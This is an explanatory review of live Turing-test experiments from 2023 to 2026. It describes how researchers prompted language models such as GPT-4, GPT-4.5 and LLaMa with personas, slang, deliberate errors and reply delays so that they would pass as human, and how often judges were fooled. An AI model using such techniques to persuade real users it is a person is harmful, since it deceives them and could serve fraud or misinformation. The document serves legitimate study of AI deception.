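# Live Turing tests as a measure of how well AI deceives people in conversation

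## What is a live Turing test, and in what sense does it measure deception?

In a live Turing test, a person (the judge) chats by text with a partner they cannot see (the witness), then says whether the witness is a human or a machine. Both human and machine witnesses are supposed to convince the judge that they are human. In some versions, the judge talks to two witnesses at once, one human and one machine, and picks the human. The test is live because the judge chooses the questions and can react to the answers. In other experiments, people read a finished transcript instead.

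Between 2023 and 2026, researchers ran tests of this kind on language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran several of the main ones. In the best known, reported in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over a real person in 73% of games.

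### Turing's imitation game

The idea comes from *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) by the British mathematician Alan Turing. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to discuss, so he replaced it with a game. A man and a woman sit in one room and a judge in another. The judge knows them only as X and Y, questions both, and must say which is the woman. Their answers are typewritten so that the judge can't identify them by voice. The man tries to make the judge choose wrongly. If asked about hair length, for example, he can describe a woman's haircut. The woman tries to help the judge. Turing thought her best strategy was to answer truthfully, although insisting that she is the woman does little good, since the man can say the same. Turing then asked whether the judge would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

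So the machine takes the role of the player who misleads. One objection to Turing's proposal was that a judge could expose the machine by giving it arithmetic problems, which it would answer too accurately. Turing replied that a machine programmed for the game would deliberately make mistakes calculated to confuse the judge. In one of his sample exchanges, the witness takes about thirty seconds to add 34957 and 70764 and answers 105621, which is 100 too low.

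Most later writers drop the man and the woman from Turing's game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* describes a version in which the witnesses are a person and a machine, and the judge has to tell which is which. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, observe that the contest is fairer if a man and a machine both pretend to be women, because both have to deceive. In the simplified game the human only has to be honest. But in the original game, a judge who is busy telling men from women may never suspect that a machine is playing, and will question it less sharply.

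Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of making a correct identification after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026), a study of machines that imitate particular people, treats this as a prediction about machines around the year 2000, separate from the test itself. The encyclopedia also separates the prediction from the test. Five minutes still became the usual length of a game.

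### One witness or two

In a three-party test, the judge questions a human and a machine side by side. In a two-party test, the judge questions one witness and says whether it is a human or a machine. Turing mentions the two-party form in passing and compares it to a viva voce, an oral examination that shows whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it by rote.

Two-party tests became common for practical reasons. They are easier to run, and the machine's score does not depend on how humanlike the other witness is (Jones and Bergen, 2024, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*). But the judge has to compare the witness with a mental picture of how people chat, rather than with a real person in a second conversation. The judge may also misjudge how many witnesses are machines, and so call nearly all of them machines or nearly all of them human. For both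 reasons, Jones and Bergen expected the three-party test to be harder for the machine. Earlier three-party tests with older language models fit that expectation, with judges spotting the machine more than 90% of the time.

The San Diego experiments all work in much the same way. The screen looks like an ordinary messaging app, split down the middle if there are two witnesses. The judge writes first, and each side sends one short message at a time. The software delays the machine's replies according to their length, because an instant paragraph would reveal that a machine wrote it. At the end, the judge gives a verdict, a confidence rating and a reason.

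### Language models, prompts and ELIZA

A language model is a program that learns from hundreds of billions of words of text which sequences of words are more probable than others. It writes by using those probabilities to continue a text. Developers usually train it further on feedback so that it follows instructions and behaves as a helpful assistant.

Without instructions, such an assistant would make a poor witness because it would admit to being an AI, as Jones and Bergen note. The researchers therefore write a prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts. In a minimal prompt, they tell the model that it is taking part in a Turing test and that its goal is to convince the judge that it is human, and they add some context, such as the rules of the game and recent news. In a persona prompt, they also describe a character to play and a way of typing.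 In the 2026 study, the character was an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Each reply depends on the prompt and on everything both sides have typed so far, so a model can in principle adjust to the particular judge, though it may not do so in practice.

ELIZA is a chatbot much simpler than a language model, written by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum in the 1960s. It looks for patterns in what the user types and fills in ready-made replies. Its best-known script imitates a psychotherapist. People nevertheless credited it with human qualities, a tendency now called the ELIZA effect. The modern experiments use ELIZA as a weak opponent to check the judges. If judges cannot tell that even ELIZA is a machine, they are probably inattentive or very credulous, and a language model's good score would mean little. Psychologists call a condition like this, with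 an answer known in advance, a manipulation check.

### From intelligence to passing as human

Turing meant his game to replace the question of whether machines can think, and for decades people argued over whether it was a good test of thought. Some critics found it too easy, because people readily see a mind in a simple program. Others found it too hard, or hard in the wrong way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an intelligent machine that refuses to lie on moral grounds, and so would fail as soon as someone asked it, "Are you a machine?" Practical contests did little to settle the argument. The best known, the Loebner Prize, ran from 1990 to 2020 without anyone winning its main award, and it mostly drew simple chatbots built to win the smaller yearly prize.

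Language models changed what people wanted from the test. In 2023 Jones and Bergen argued that it was worth running regardless of what it showed about intelligence, because the ability to make someone believe they are talking to a person matters by itself. That ability could serve misinformation and erode trust between real people. By 2026 they were describing the test as one of humanlikeness. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's announcement of the 2026 study, Bergen explains that AI already answers many questions faster and more accurately than people do, so raw brainpower no longer separates the two. If anything, a witness who knows too much looks like a machine. *RogueAI* (2026), which proposes a different kind of deception test, also reports that models now routinely pass the imitation game in casual settings and that few researchers take this as evidence of intelligence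 in any robust sense.

A verdict measures humanlikeness only indirectly. It reflects how well the witness fits the judge's idea of a person and how badly it fits the judge's idea of an AI. Those ideas can be wrong, and they change as people get used to chatbots.

In *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, Gonçalves (2025) argues that Turing wanted to know whether a machine could learn well enough to pass for human, and that deception was only a playful means to that end. He blames Weizenbaum for the view that the point was to fool people. Weizenbaum left out the learning and asked how little machinery it takes to make people see intelligence. Gonçalves cites a 1951 lecture in which Turing called it "a gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's education so that the machine developed into a form its makers had chosen beforehand.

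A persona prompt looks a lot like the coaching Turing disliked. Jones and Bergen developed theirs over many rounds by studying transcripts and verdicts from earlier games. Such coaching is a fair objection to treating a good score as proof of intelligence. It is a much weaker objection to using the score to measure whether a machine can fool people, since a fraudster would coach the machine too.

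### What counts as deception

In everyday use, lying means saying something you do not believe and intending someone else to believe it. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model has beliefs or intentions, so a definition like this would keep the research from getting started. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion by AI, instead defines deception by its effect. It defines persuasion as influence that works through a person's thinking, manipulation as persuasion that works covertly by exploiting weaknesses in how the person decides, and deception as manipulation that works by producing a false belief. In a Turing test, the false belief is that the machine is a real person.

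This definition does not require the machine to intend anything, so it also covers a chatbot that misleads a user through an innocent error. The review's two authors acknowledge that ordinary usage would not call this deception. They therefore keep a narrower term, strategic deception, for a system that misleads selectively, depending on its instructions or rewards, and could produce true statements under different ones. A machine witness seems to meet the narrower definition as well, because the same model that says it is an AI when it has no persona prompt will claim to be a student or an office worker when the prompt calls for one.

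That selectivity comes from the researchers, who tell the machine to pass as human. Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models". A high score therefore shows that a model can deceive when asked to, but not how often it would do so unasked.

In a three-party test, the judge knows that exactly one of the two witnesses is a machine, and in a two-party test, the judge knows that the only witness may be one. Most people who meet a bot online have no such warning and are not spending the whole conversation trying to detect it. Jones and Bergen conclude that their results probably set a lower bound on how often such deception would work in more natural settings. This inference is plausible, but their experiment did not test it, because it had no group of unsuspecting judges for comparison.

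A judge can also choose the machine without believing it is human, because the test requires a choice and someone who is guessing will sometimes be wrong. The confidence ratings help here, since a judge who is fairly sure of a wrong answer is a better example of deception than one who guessed. In the three-party form, a judge who takes the machine for a human also takes a human for a machine, so some of the machine's wins may owe as much to an unconvincing human as to a convincing machine.

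### Theory of mind, in stories and in conversation

Misleading someone is easier if you know what they expect. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to work out what another person believes, wants or expects, and the review by Jones and Bergen lists it among the things that could make a language model persuasive. Researchers usually test for it with a vignette, a short written story followed by a question about what a character believes.

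In *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested people and GPT-3, an early language model, on stories like this one. Sean puts his book in a box and leaves the room. While he is away, Anna moves the book to a basket. Sean comes back and wants to read. Where does he think the book is? The right answer is the box, which requires separating Sean's belief from the facts. In a second version, Sean watches Anna move the book, so the right answer is the basket. GPT-3 favoured the right place in 74.5% of cases, against 82.7% for people. The gap depends on excluding participants who failed the attention checks. With them included, and counting only answers that named one of the two places, the human figure fell to 73.1%.

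Later models did well on many such stories, and an argument began over what their success meant. The psychologist Tomer Ullman altered a standard story in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and forms a false belief about its contents. He made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that GPT-3.5 could pass the original story and still miss that the belief had changed in the new one. GPT-3.5 is old now, but the worry about the method doesn't depend on that model. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) compares the problem to a test of self-recognition in which an animal sees a red dot on its own forehead in a mirror. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but nobody would learn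 anything about self-recognition. Developers can also train a model on test items once these are public, which raises its score without necessarily changing how it reaches its answers.

Another criticism is that these tests only require the model to state what a character believes, not to act on that knowledge. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls this the knowing-doing gap. In one experiment that Hu and colleagues describe, GPT-4 could track what people in a social scene believed but had trouble using that to choose suitable actions. *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (2025) argues more generally that if theory of mind is an ability to respond to continuing feedback from other people, a fixed test is the wrong way to measure it.

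Live Turing tests appeal to researchers largely because they avoid several of these problems. There is no list of questions to memorise, and a judge who suspects a stock answer can ask a follow-up, change the subject or type nonsense to see how the witness responds. The witness has to use what the judge reveals during the conversation. The test also measures the belief of a real person who is trying not to be fooled.

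Researchers have less control in a live test than in the story of Sean and Anna. In the story, one detail decides the right answer, so researchers can change that detail and see whether the model's answer changes accordingly. A live game produces a single verdict from several minutes of talk, and the witness's spelling, its jokes and the judge's mood may all have affected that verdict. A machine that typed in lower case and teased every judge in the same way might win many games without forming any picture of the judge.

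## What happened when judges questioned one partner at a time?

In the first large live tests of language models, judges questioned one witness at a time. Across four of these tests, published between 2023 and 2025, the headline pass rate for machines rose from about 40% to 77%. The models are now old (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, among others), so the figures are not a guide to current systems. The tests also differed in length, in who the judges were and in what the players were trying to do, which may explain some of the rise.

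### Human or Not?

The biggest of the four was an online game that the Israeli company AI21 Labs launched in 2023. Players chatted with a stranger for two minutes and then guessed whether the stranger was a person or a bot. In the first month, more than 1.5 million people made over 10 million guesses. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) reports that players were right 68% of the time overall. They were right 73% of the time with a human partner and 60% of the time with a bot, so bots passed as human in 40% of games. The overall figure is closer to 73% than to 60% because more of the guesses were about people.

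Players had 20 seconds and at most 100 characters for each message, and had to wait for a reply before writing again. Each side usually sent four or five messages. The bots ran on several language models, including GPT-4 and AI21's own Jurassic-2. Each bot had a persona, typically with a name, an age, a job and a home town, and some made deliberate spelling mistakes. The developers also gave the bots local news and weather, and programmed some to leave the chat if a player was offensive. The 40% is therefore an average over many personas and several models.

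Jannai and colleagues compare the 68% with Turing's prediction that judges would be right no more than 70% of the time. They concede that their chats lasted two minutes, while Turing specified five. A bigger problem is that the 68% includes chats between two people, where there was no machine to find, so the 60% for chats with bots is the better figure to compare with Turing's.

The game also made each player both judge and witness, so players spent part of their two minutes trying to prove they were human. They could set other goals for themselves too, and many pretended to be bots. Variants of "As an AI language model" were among the most common phrases in people's messages. AI21 had tried to discourage this by never telling players what their partner had guessed. The pretending probably helped the real bots pass as human, because when a bot's message made no sense, players often concluded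 that a person was imitating a bot.

Jones and Bergen criticised the game for having no baseline, which left open the possibility that players were not paying attention. The results partly rule this out, because players judged people to be human 73% of the time and bots 40% of the time, whereas blind guessing would have produced equal rates. But nobody knows how a crude program such as ELIZA would have done in the same two minutes.

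One result from Jones and Bergen's test, described next, suggests that AI21's format made it easier for bots to pass as human. They ran one of AI21's published characters on GPT-4 and gave judges up to five minutes, with nothing to do except judge. It passed in 21% of 43 games. The result comes from one character and a small sample, so it can't show how much of the difference came from the extra time.

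### A public test with separate roles

Jones and Bergen ran their test on a public website and recruited players through social media. Judges only had to decide whether their partner was human, and human witnesses only had to convince the judge that they were. Each game lasted up to five minutes, with messages of up to 300 characters. The machine witnesses were ELIZA and 45 combinations of a model (GPT-4 or GPT-3.5), a prompt and a setting for how random the model's wording was. The software matched players in a waiting room at random with a person or a machine. It made them wait about as long for a machine as recent players had waited for a person, so that they couldn't use the wait to tell which they had been given.

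Matching was no longer random when only one player was online, because that player met one machine after another. Some players told the researchers that they had come to expect a machine before the chat began. Jones and Bergen therefore dropped every game in which the judge's last three partners had all been machines. This removed 2,104 of the 6,845 games that 1,979 people had completed. They dropped another 11 because the judge mentioned knowing the witness, which left 4,730 games.

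The exclusions dealt with the worst of the problem, but only 793 of the remaining games, about one in six, had a human witness. A judge who realised this could have scored well by answering "machine" every time. Jones and Bergen did find a general bias towards machine verdicts, and suspected that players assumed few other people were online or strongly disliked the idea of being fooled. Such a bias lowers the pass rate of every witness, including real people.

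The best GPT-4 witness, code-named Dragon, passed in 49.7% of its 855 games, compared with 66% for people, 22% for ELIZA and 20% for the best GPT-3.5 witness. Dragon was the most successful of many GPT-4 witnesses, and the worst passed in only 6% of games. But Dragon played so many games that luck can't have contributed much to its score, which was statistically indistinguishable from 50% and clearly below that of people.

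Lower figures from an earlier version of the paper still circulate. In October 2023, after 1,405 usable games, Jones and Bergen reported 41% for the best GPT-4 witness, 63% for people, 27% for ELIZA and 14% for the best GPT-3.5 witness. The final version, which they presented at a computational linguistics conference in June 2024, has a higher GPT-4 figure because they had since added Dragon, another GPT-4 witness. Dragon's prompt was a lightly edited copy of the one used for the witness that scored 41%, with an instruction to be less informal.

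The players were unpaid volunteers, and Jones and Bergen warn that such a group is unlikely to represent the general population. The players also had little reason to try hard. Almost half played only one game, and about a third of all games ended within two minutes. Some human witnesses posed as an AI for fun, as players of *Human or Not?* had done, and some judges gave this habit as their reason for a human verdict. Jones and Bergen think the test may have underrated people and overrated machines as a result.

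Dragon also faced mostly new judges. The judge was playing for the first time in 709 of its 855 games, compared with only 308 of the 793 games with human witnesses. This matters because Jones and Bergen found that judges got better with practice. In first games alone, Dragon passed in 51% and people in 63%, a smaller gap than the overall one. These figures imply that against returning judges, Dragon passed in only a little over 40% of its games and people in about 68% of theirs. The figure for Dragon rests on fewer than 150 games, but it suggests that the overall pass rate of 49.7% mostly describes how GPT-4 did against beginners.

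Jones and Bergen called the overall result ambiguous. Dragon reached the 50% expected if judges couldn't tell it from a person, but actual people scored higher. A witness that said nothing would also score 50% if judges guessed. Jones and Bergen planned a more controlled test, with hypotheses fixed in advance.

### The controlled study of 2024

For the next study, Jones and Bergen recruited 500 people through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research, and randomly assigned them to five groups of about 100. One group served as human witnesses. The other four were judges, and each group questioned one kind of witness: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, ELIZA or a person. Everyone played only one game of up to five minutes, so no one could improve with practice or face several machine partners in a row. The researchers excluded 32 people who had used their website before and 7 who ended the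 game before the witness had sent a message.

The researchers also preregistered the study by publishing their predictions and planned analyses before collecting the data. This prevents them from trying many analyses and reporting only the one that came out best. Both language models used a version of Dragon's prompt adapted to tell the model that it was a Prolific worker.

GPT-4 passed in 54% of games, GPT-3.5 in 50%, ELIZA in 22% and people in 67%. Three of the five predictions were correct: judges were no better than chance at identifying GPT-4 but could identify ELIZA, people passed more often than GPT-4, and GPT-4 passed more often than ELIZA. The other two, that GPT-4 would beat GPT-3.5 and that judges who knew more about language models would be more accurate, failed.

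Jones and Bergen concluded that GPT-4 had passed this version of the test because its pass rate was not significantly below 50%, while ELIZA's was. They added that the judges did not seem to be guessing, since those who called GPT-4 human reported an average confidence of 73%.

The estimates are rough because each machine had only 100 games. The 95% interval for GPT-4's pass rate runs from 44% to 63%, so it may fool judges in slightly less than half of games or in nearly two-thirds. ELIZA's interval, 15% to 31%, is entirely below GPT-4's.

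GPT-4's result agrees with the public test when only judges' first games are compared. All the Prolific judges were playing for the first time, and in first games on the public site, Dragon had passed in 51% and people in 63%. GPT-3.5's result is much harder to reconcile with the public test. With Dragon's prompt, it had passed in only 14% of 28 public games, but it reached 50% on Prolific. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The researchers had edited the prompt slightly, the judges were different people, and the version of GPT-3.5 may have been different, but none of these changes obviously explains the increase.

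GPT-3.5 also passed by the standard that GPT-4 met. Either GPT-3.5 was already a convincing conversationalist when given the right instructions, or a first-time judge with five minutes is not hard to fool, or both.

Judges may also have underestimated how many witnesses were machines. They were told that the software would match them at random with a human or an AI, which many people would take to mean even odds. But three judges in four met a machine, because there were three kinds of machine and only one group of people. Judges called about 48% of all witnesses human, when only 25% were. If they had known the true proportion, they would probably have answered "machine" more often, which would have lowered all the pass rates. ELIZA would most likely still have come last and people first. But GPT-4's pass rate was 54%, so a modest drop could have put it significantly below 50%, which would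 have meant failing the test.

### A replication with undergraduates

The final version of the study appeared in June 2025 at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Jones and Bergen, now with Ishika Rathi and Sydney Taylor as co-authors, kept the Prolific results and added a second experiment on undergraduates. In that experiment, OpenAI's newer GPT-4o, given the same persona prompt, passed in 77% of games, while people passed in 71%. The researchers had originally called the Prolific study the first robust demonstration that a machine passes a two-party test. In the final version they qualified this claim with "on some interpretations", which seems right, since the Prolific study's 54% meets a threshold of 50% but falls short of how often people pass.

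*Judging the Judges*, a companion paper by Rathi, Bergen and Jones from the same year, describes the undergraduate experiment. The 111 students took part for course credit and, unlike the Prolific workers, played several rounds. In each round, a student had a 50% chance of judging a machine, a 25% chance of judging a person and a 25% chance of being a witness. They completed 616 games, 395 of them with machines. The machine witnesses were ELIZA and GPT-4o with nine different prompts, which included the persona prompt from the earlier studies, one for a sarcastic, moody character and a minimal prompt. The software never paired a student with the same machine twice.

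Across all these games, judges were right 64% of the time (71% with people and 60% with machines). The machines together passed in 40% of games, the same as in *Human or Not?* two years earlier, and people were judged human about as often as they had been then. The 77% is the score of GPT-4o with one prompt, while the 40% averages that score with those of ELIZA, the minimal prompt and the rest. Anyone comparing pass rates across studies has to check whether each figure is for a single system or an average.

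GPT-4o's six-point lead over people is too small to show that it outperformed them. No student could meet the same machine twice, so the persona witness played at most 111 games, and a gap that size could easily arise by chance in so few. The result does support the claim that GPT-4o did about as well as people, which GPT-4 had not done.

When Jones and Bergen published their three-party study in 2026, they cited the 54% for GPT-4 and the 77% for GPT-4o side by side. The newer model is the most likely reason for the jump, but the judges had also changed, from paid adults with an average age of 35 to students, and so had the number of games each judge played. Neither change looks like the main cause. Judges on the public site had improved with practice, so repeated rounds should, if anything, have lowered GPT-4o's score. And in the 2026 study, undergraduates were harder to fool than Prolific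 workers. Having the students judge GPT-4 as well would have settled the question, but they never did.

### Why did people pass in only about two thirds of games?

Across all four tests, judges took between 27% and 34% of real people for machines.

| Test | Time limit | Games | Machines' pass rate | People's pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Human or Not?* | 2 minutes | over 10 million guesses | 40% (all bots) | 73% |
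| Public test | 5 minutes | 4,730 | 49.7% (best GPT-4 witness) | 66% |
| Prolific study | 5 minutes | 402 | 54% (GPT-4) | 67% |
| Undergraduate replication | 5 minutes | 616 | 77% (GPT-4o, persona prompt) | 71% |

Human witnesses do not score close to 100%, which Jones and Bergen explain by what judges believe about AI. When machines were bad at conversation, a fluent and sensible answer was good evidence of a person. Once judges think a machine could have written the same answer, it is much weaker evidence, and they will mistake some of the people who give it for machines. On this account, the human pass rate depends on what judges think AI can do as well as on the witnesses.

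The account is plausible, but none of the four tests checks it directly, which would require judges with different beliefs about AI to question the same people. If it were the full explanation, the human pass rate should also have fallen as models improved, but it stayed roughly the same between 2023 and 2025. The tests differ too much for this to be strong evidence against the account.

Pranks are another possible explanation, but probably a minor one. Jannai and colleagues looked at players who used phrases typical of an AI and found that 75.3% of their partners still recognised them as human, slightly more than the average for all players. The players most often mistaken for bots did better by reusing replies that real bots had given them. On Prolific, where witnesses were paid study participants rather than visitors to a game, people still passed in only 67% of games.

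People also behave in ways that judges associate with machines. One Prolific judge was completely certain of having talked to an AI, because the replies took a long time and the witness wouldn't name the place where they grew up. The witness was a person, and it is normal caution not to tell a stranger where you grew up. Politeness also seems to make people harder to recognise as human. In *Human or Not?*, partners recognised very polite players as human 69.2% of the time and rude or vulgar ones 86.7% of the time. They recognised players who asked for things that an AI would normally refuse to do 85.1% of the time. These are correlations, and rude players may have differed in other ways, but they fit the idea that witnesses are more likely to be judged human if they do what a commercial chatbot would not.

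Human witnesses also had less preparation than the machines. Those on Prolific were new to the website, had one attempt each, and couldn't know what their judge would find suspicious. GPT-4 had a prompt informed by earlier games.

Careless judging doesn't seem to be the main cause either. In the Prolific study, judges who felt surer of their verdict were more often right about ELIZA but more often wrong about human witnesses. Many of those who mistook a person for a machine apparently had a definite idea of how a machine writes, and the person happened to match it.

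## What happened when judges compared a machine with a person?

In some of the two-party tests, judges were probably wrong about how many witnesses were machines. The three-party test avoids this problem because the judge knows that exactly one of the two witnesses is human. A judge who suspects both still has to pick one as the human, so general suspicion no longer lowers the machine's score.

The judge can also ask both witnesses the same question and compare their answers, instead of relying on an idea of how people chat. A judge in a two-party test might take a stiff or evasive person for a machine, but in a direct comparison that person can still be picked as the human if the machine seems worse.

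A machine's win rate is the share of games in which the judge picks it as the human, so guessing would give 50%. Every win for the machine is a loss for a person, so there is no separate human pass rate. Jones and Bergen argue that a good score in a two-party test shows only that people easily mistake the machine for a person, whereas a 50% win rate in a three-party test shows that people can't tell the two apart, provided they were trying.

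The format has one disadvantage for judges, who must divide their time between two conversations. In a five-minute game, each witness may have to answer only a few questions.

### One small model in both formats

In *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) ran both kinds of test on Llama 3.2 1B, a very small language model from Meta, with and without a persona prompt. The judges came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay.

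In the single chat, judges were right in 44% of games when the model had a persona and 68% when it didn't. With two chats side by side, they were right in 71% of games with the persona and 93% without it. Each figure comes from only 29 to 41 games, but both increases from the single chat to two chats are larger than chance would usually produce.

The researchers also changed several other things. The double chat lasted five minutes, while the single chat lasted two. In the double chat, the judge and the human witness each earned a bonus equal to their basic pay if the judge was right. Both also had to pass a short quiz on the instructions, which filtered out people who weren't paying attention. Any of these changes could have made the machine easier to catch.

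The accuracy figures aren't quite comparable either. In the single chat, the partner was always a machine, although the judges thought it might be a person, so a judge who answered "machine" every time would have scored 100%. That habit wouldn't have helped in the double chat, where judges had to tell a machine from a person. The experiment therefore shows that judges identified a weak model more often in a longer, better-paid test with a human for comparison, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the comparison.

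With a persona prompt, even this tiny model fooled more than half of its judges in a two-minute single chat, which fits the suspicion that a short two-party test is not very demanding.

### Two tests in which judges nearly always caught the machine

Machines had done poorly in two other tests before the San Diego researchers published their three-party results. In one, Restrepo Echavarría had ten judges question ChatGPT-4 and a person over WhatsApp for about seven minutes, and nine correctly identified the machine.

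If ten judges were guessing, nine or more would be right only about 1% of the time. So these judges could probably tell ChatGPT-4 from a person, but ten games are too few to show how reliably. The result is compatible with a true accuracy from about 56% to nearly 100%. Giunti (2025) disputes Restrepo Echavarría's conclusion that ChatGPT-4 fails the test, in a critique with the same main title, *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*.

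It also matters whether the judges could compare the witnesses directly. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, complain that Restrepo Echavarría doesn't specify whether the judges held the two chats at the same time or one after the other. If the chats were consecutive, the judges did well despite having less opportunity to compare the witnesses' answers. The judges said they recognised ChatGPT-4 because its answers were more intelligent than the person's, which suggests that its answers did little to disguise its knowledge.

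Temtsin and colleagues ran the larger test and followed Turing's 1950 instructions as closely as they could. They recruited people at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand and excluded anyone from computer science or philosophy, because Turing had said the judge should not be an expert on machines. The judge sat in one room with two laptops, one for each witness, while the human witness sat in another room. Everyone practised with the chat program first and played only one game. Games had no time limit. When judges had decided, they put a note reading "COMPUTER" on one laptop and one reading "HUMAN" on the other.

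The machine was GPT-4-Turbo. Judges identified it in 36 of the 37 games left after the researchers dropped those with server trouble or confused players. The games took 14 minutes on average.

Temtsin and colleagues also ran 37 games of Turing's original kind, in which a man pretends to be a woman, to make the comparison Turing had proposed. Judges were wrong in 21 of these games but only once when a machine played, so GPT-4-Turbo failed by Turing's standard as clearly as by the usual 50% one. The two standards were close because the judges' 16 correct answers out of 37 were statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

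It's less clear that GPT-4-Turbo had a fair chance. The prompt instructed it to play a Canterbury student, with grammatical errors and missing punctuation, but also to answer in formal language and seldom ask questions. Few students chat like that with a stranger. The prompt also instructed the model to wait before answering, as a person would, which a language model can't do by itself because the software controls when a reply appears. Unless the software added a pause, the speed of the replies could have revealed that it was a machine.

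### The San Diego experiments

Jones and Bergen prepared their machines much more thoroughly. In a pilot study, they tried five prompts and seven language models on judges and kept the most successful. These were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, both prompted to act as an introverted young person who used slang. They released their first results in March 2025, and the final version appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026.

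The researchers ran the main experiment twice and preregistered it both times. The first group was 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego, who were 21 years old on average and took part for course credit. The second was 158 paid Prolific workers, whose average age was 39.

Everyone played eight rounds, four as judge and four as human witness. Judges had up to five minutes in total for both conversations, and each message could have at most 300 characters. They could give their verdict early, and they never found out whether they had been right.

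Each person judged four rounds, with a different machine in each: GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt, LLaMa with the persona prompt, one of those two models with a minimal prompt, and a weak opponent, which was either ELIZA or the older GPT-4o with a minimal prompt. Because no one judged the same machine twice, a few unusually gullible people couldn't have produced a high win rate by themselves.

The prompts included information that the human players would share. For example, they included the psychology department's class schedule for models playing against students, and the amount the study paid for those on Prolific. Judges therefore couldn't easily catch a model by asking about something every participant would know.

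After exclusions, 1,023 games remained. The median game lasted 4.2 minutes, with eight messages in each conversation, so a typical judge sent each witness about four messages before deciding. Rahimov and colleagues note that conversations in their own five-minute test were longer, at 14 messages. Their judges could earn a bonus, which may have made them more persistent.

The table gives the win rates, with the number of games in brackets. It also includes a later experiment with 15-minute games.

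| Machine and prompt | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Both groups, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% (107) | 76% (147) | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5, persona | not tested | not tested | not tested | 59% (150) |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% (108) | 65% (139) | 56% | 56% (151) |
| ELIZA | 18% (60) | 27% (73) | 23% | 17% (95) |
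| GPT-4o, minimal | 17% (54) | 25% (71) | 21% | not tested |

Judges in both groups picked GPT-4.5 as the human over the real person in significantly more than half of its games. That result depended on the persona prompt, since with a minimal prompt judges picked GPT-4.5 and LLaMa each in fewer than 40% of their games.

The evidence for LLaMa is weaker. Its overall win rate of 56% combines a clear success on Prolific with a less certain result among students. It won 45% of its games with students, which counts as passing by the researchers' criterion because it was not significantly below chance. But with 108 games, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 55%, so a larger study might have found that students could tell LLaMa from their classmates slightly more often than not.

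Every machine did worse against students than against Prolific workers. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students had more in common with each other, and so could check whether a witness knew the latest slang or where people on campus go for lunch. That is plausible, but the groups also differed in age and in what they received for taking part. The machine's persona, a slangy young introvert, may also have mattered. It competed with real students in one experiment and mostly with older adults in the other, and nobody knows which comparison favors the machine. The researchers also looked for characteristics that made someone a good judge, but neither age, knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots predicted accuracy in both groups.

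### Were the judges paying attention?

Rahimov and colleagues criticise the San Diego design. Players took turns as judge and witness and read the instructions for both roles together, which may have confused them. They did not have to pass a quiz and could not earn a bonus. Judges also failed to spot even ELIZA in nearly a quarter of games, which Rahimov and colleagues take as a sign that something was wrong with the test.

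Money and a quiz probably made some difference to how well judges did. In Rahimov and colleagues' double chat, judges caught the small model without a persona in 27 of 29 games (93%), while the San Diego judges caught GPT-4o with a minimal prompt in 79% of theirs. The comparison is rough because the models were very different.

Inattention can't explain the main result, though, which is that judges picked GPT-4.5 much more than half the time. Judges who don't care about the task or don't understand it pick more or less at random, which pulls every win rate towards 50%. That would raise ELIZA's score and might raise LLaMa's, but it would lower GPT-4.5's. More attentive judges might have picked GPT-4.5 less often, but only if they noticed something the others missed.

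Rahimov and colleagues also object to the repeated rounds. They argue that a judge who has caught one machine may expect the next to behave the same way, and they note that accuracy fell as the games went on. Jones and Bergen found a relationship between accuracy and the number of games played only among the Prolific workers. Tired or misled judges might account for a few points of a machine's score in that group, but they don't explain why GPT-4.5 also won 69% of its games against students, for whom the researchers found no such relationship.

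### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Five minutes and four messages may be too little to expose a good imitation, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new Prolific workers and 15-minute games that judges couldn't end early. Each person played four rounds, two in each role, which gave 396 games. The median conversation had 22 messages, nearly three times as many as before.

OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers gave the same persona prompt to the newer GPT-5. It won 59% of its games, marginally more than chance. LLaMa won 56%, and ELIZA 17%. Even with three times as long to ask questions, judges couldn't reliably pick the human over either language model.

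Extra time probably helps judges a little. LLaMa won 56% overall in both the five-minute and 15-minute experiments, but the five-minute figure includes the students, who were harder to fool. Among Prolific workers alone, LLaMa's win rate fell from 65% to 56% with the longer games, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Neither drop is statistically significant on its own, but they are similar in size and both are in the direction one would expect if time helps the judge. In the five-minute games, judges who talked for longer were also more often right about LLaMa, although in the 15-minute games the number of messages had no effect on accuracy.

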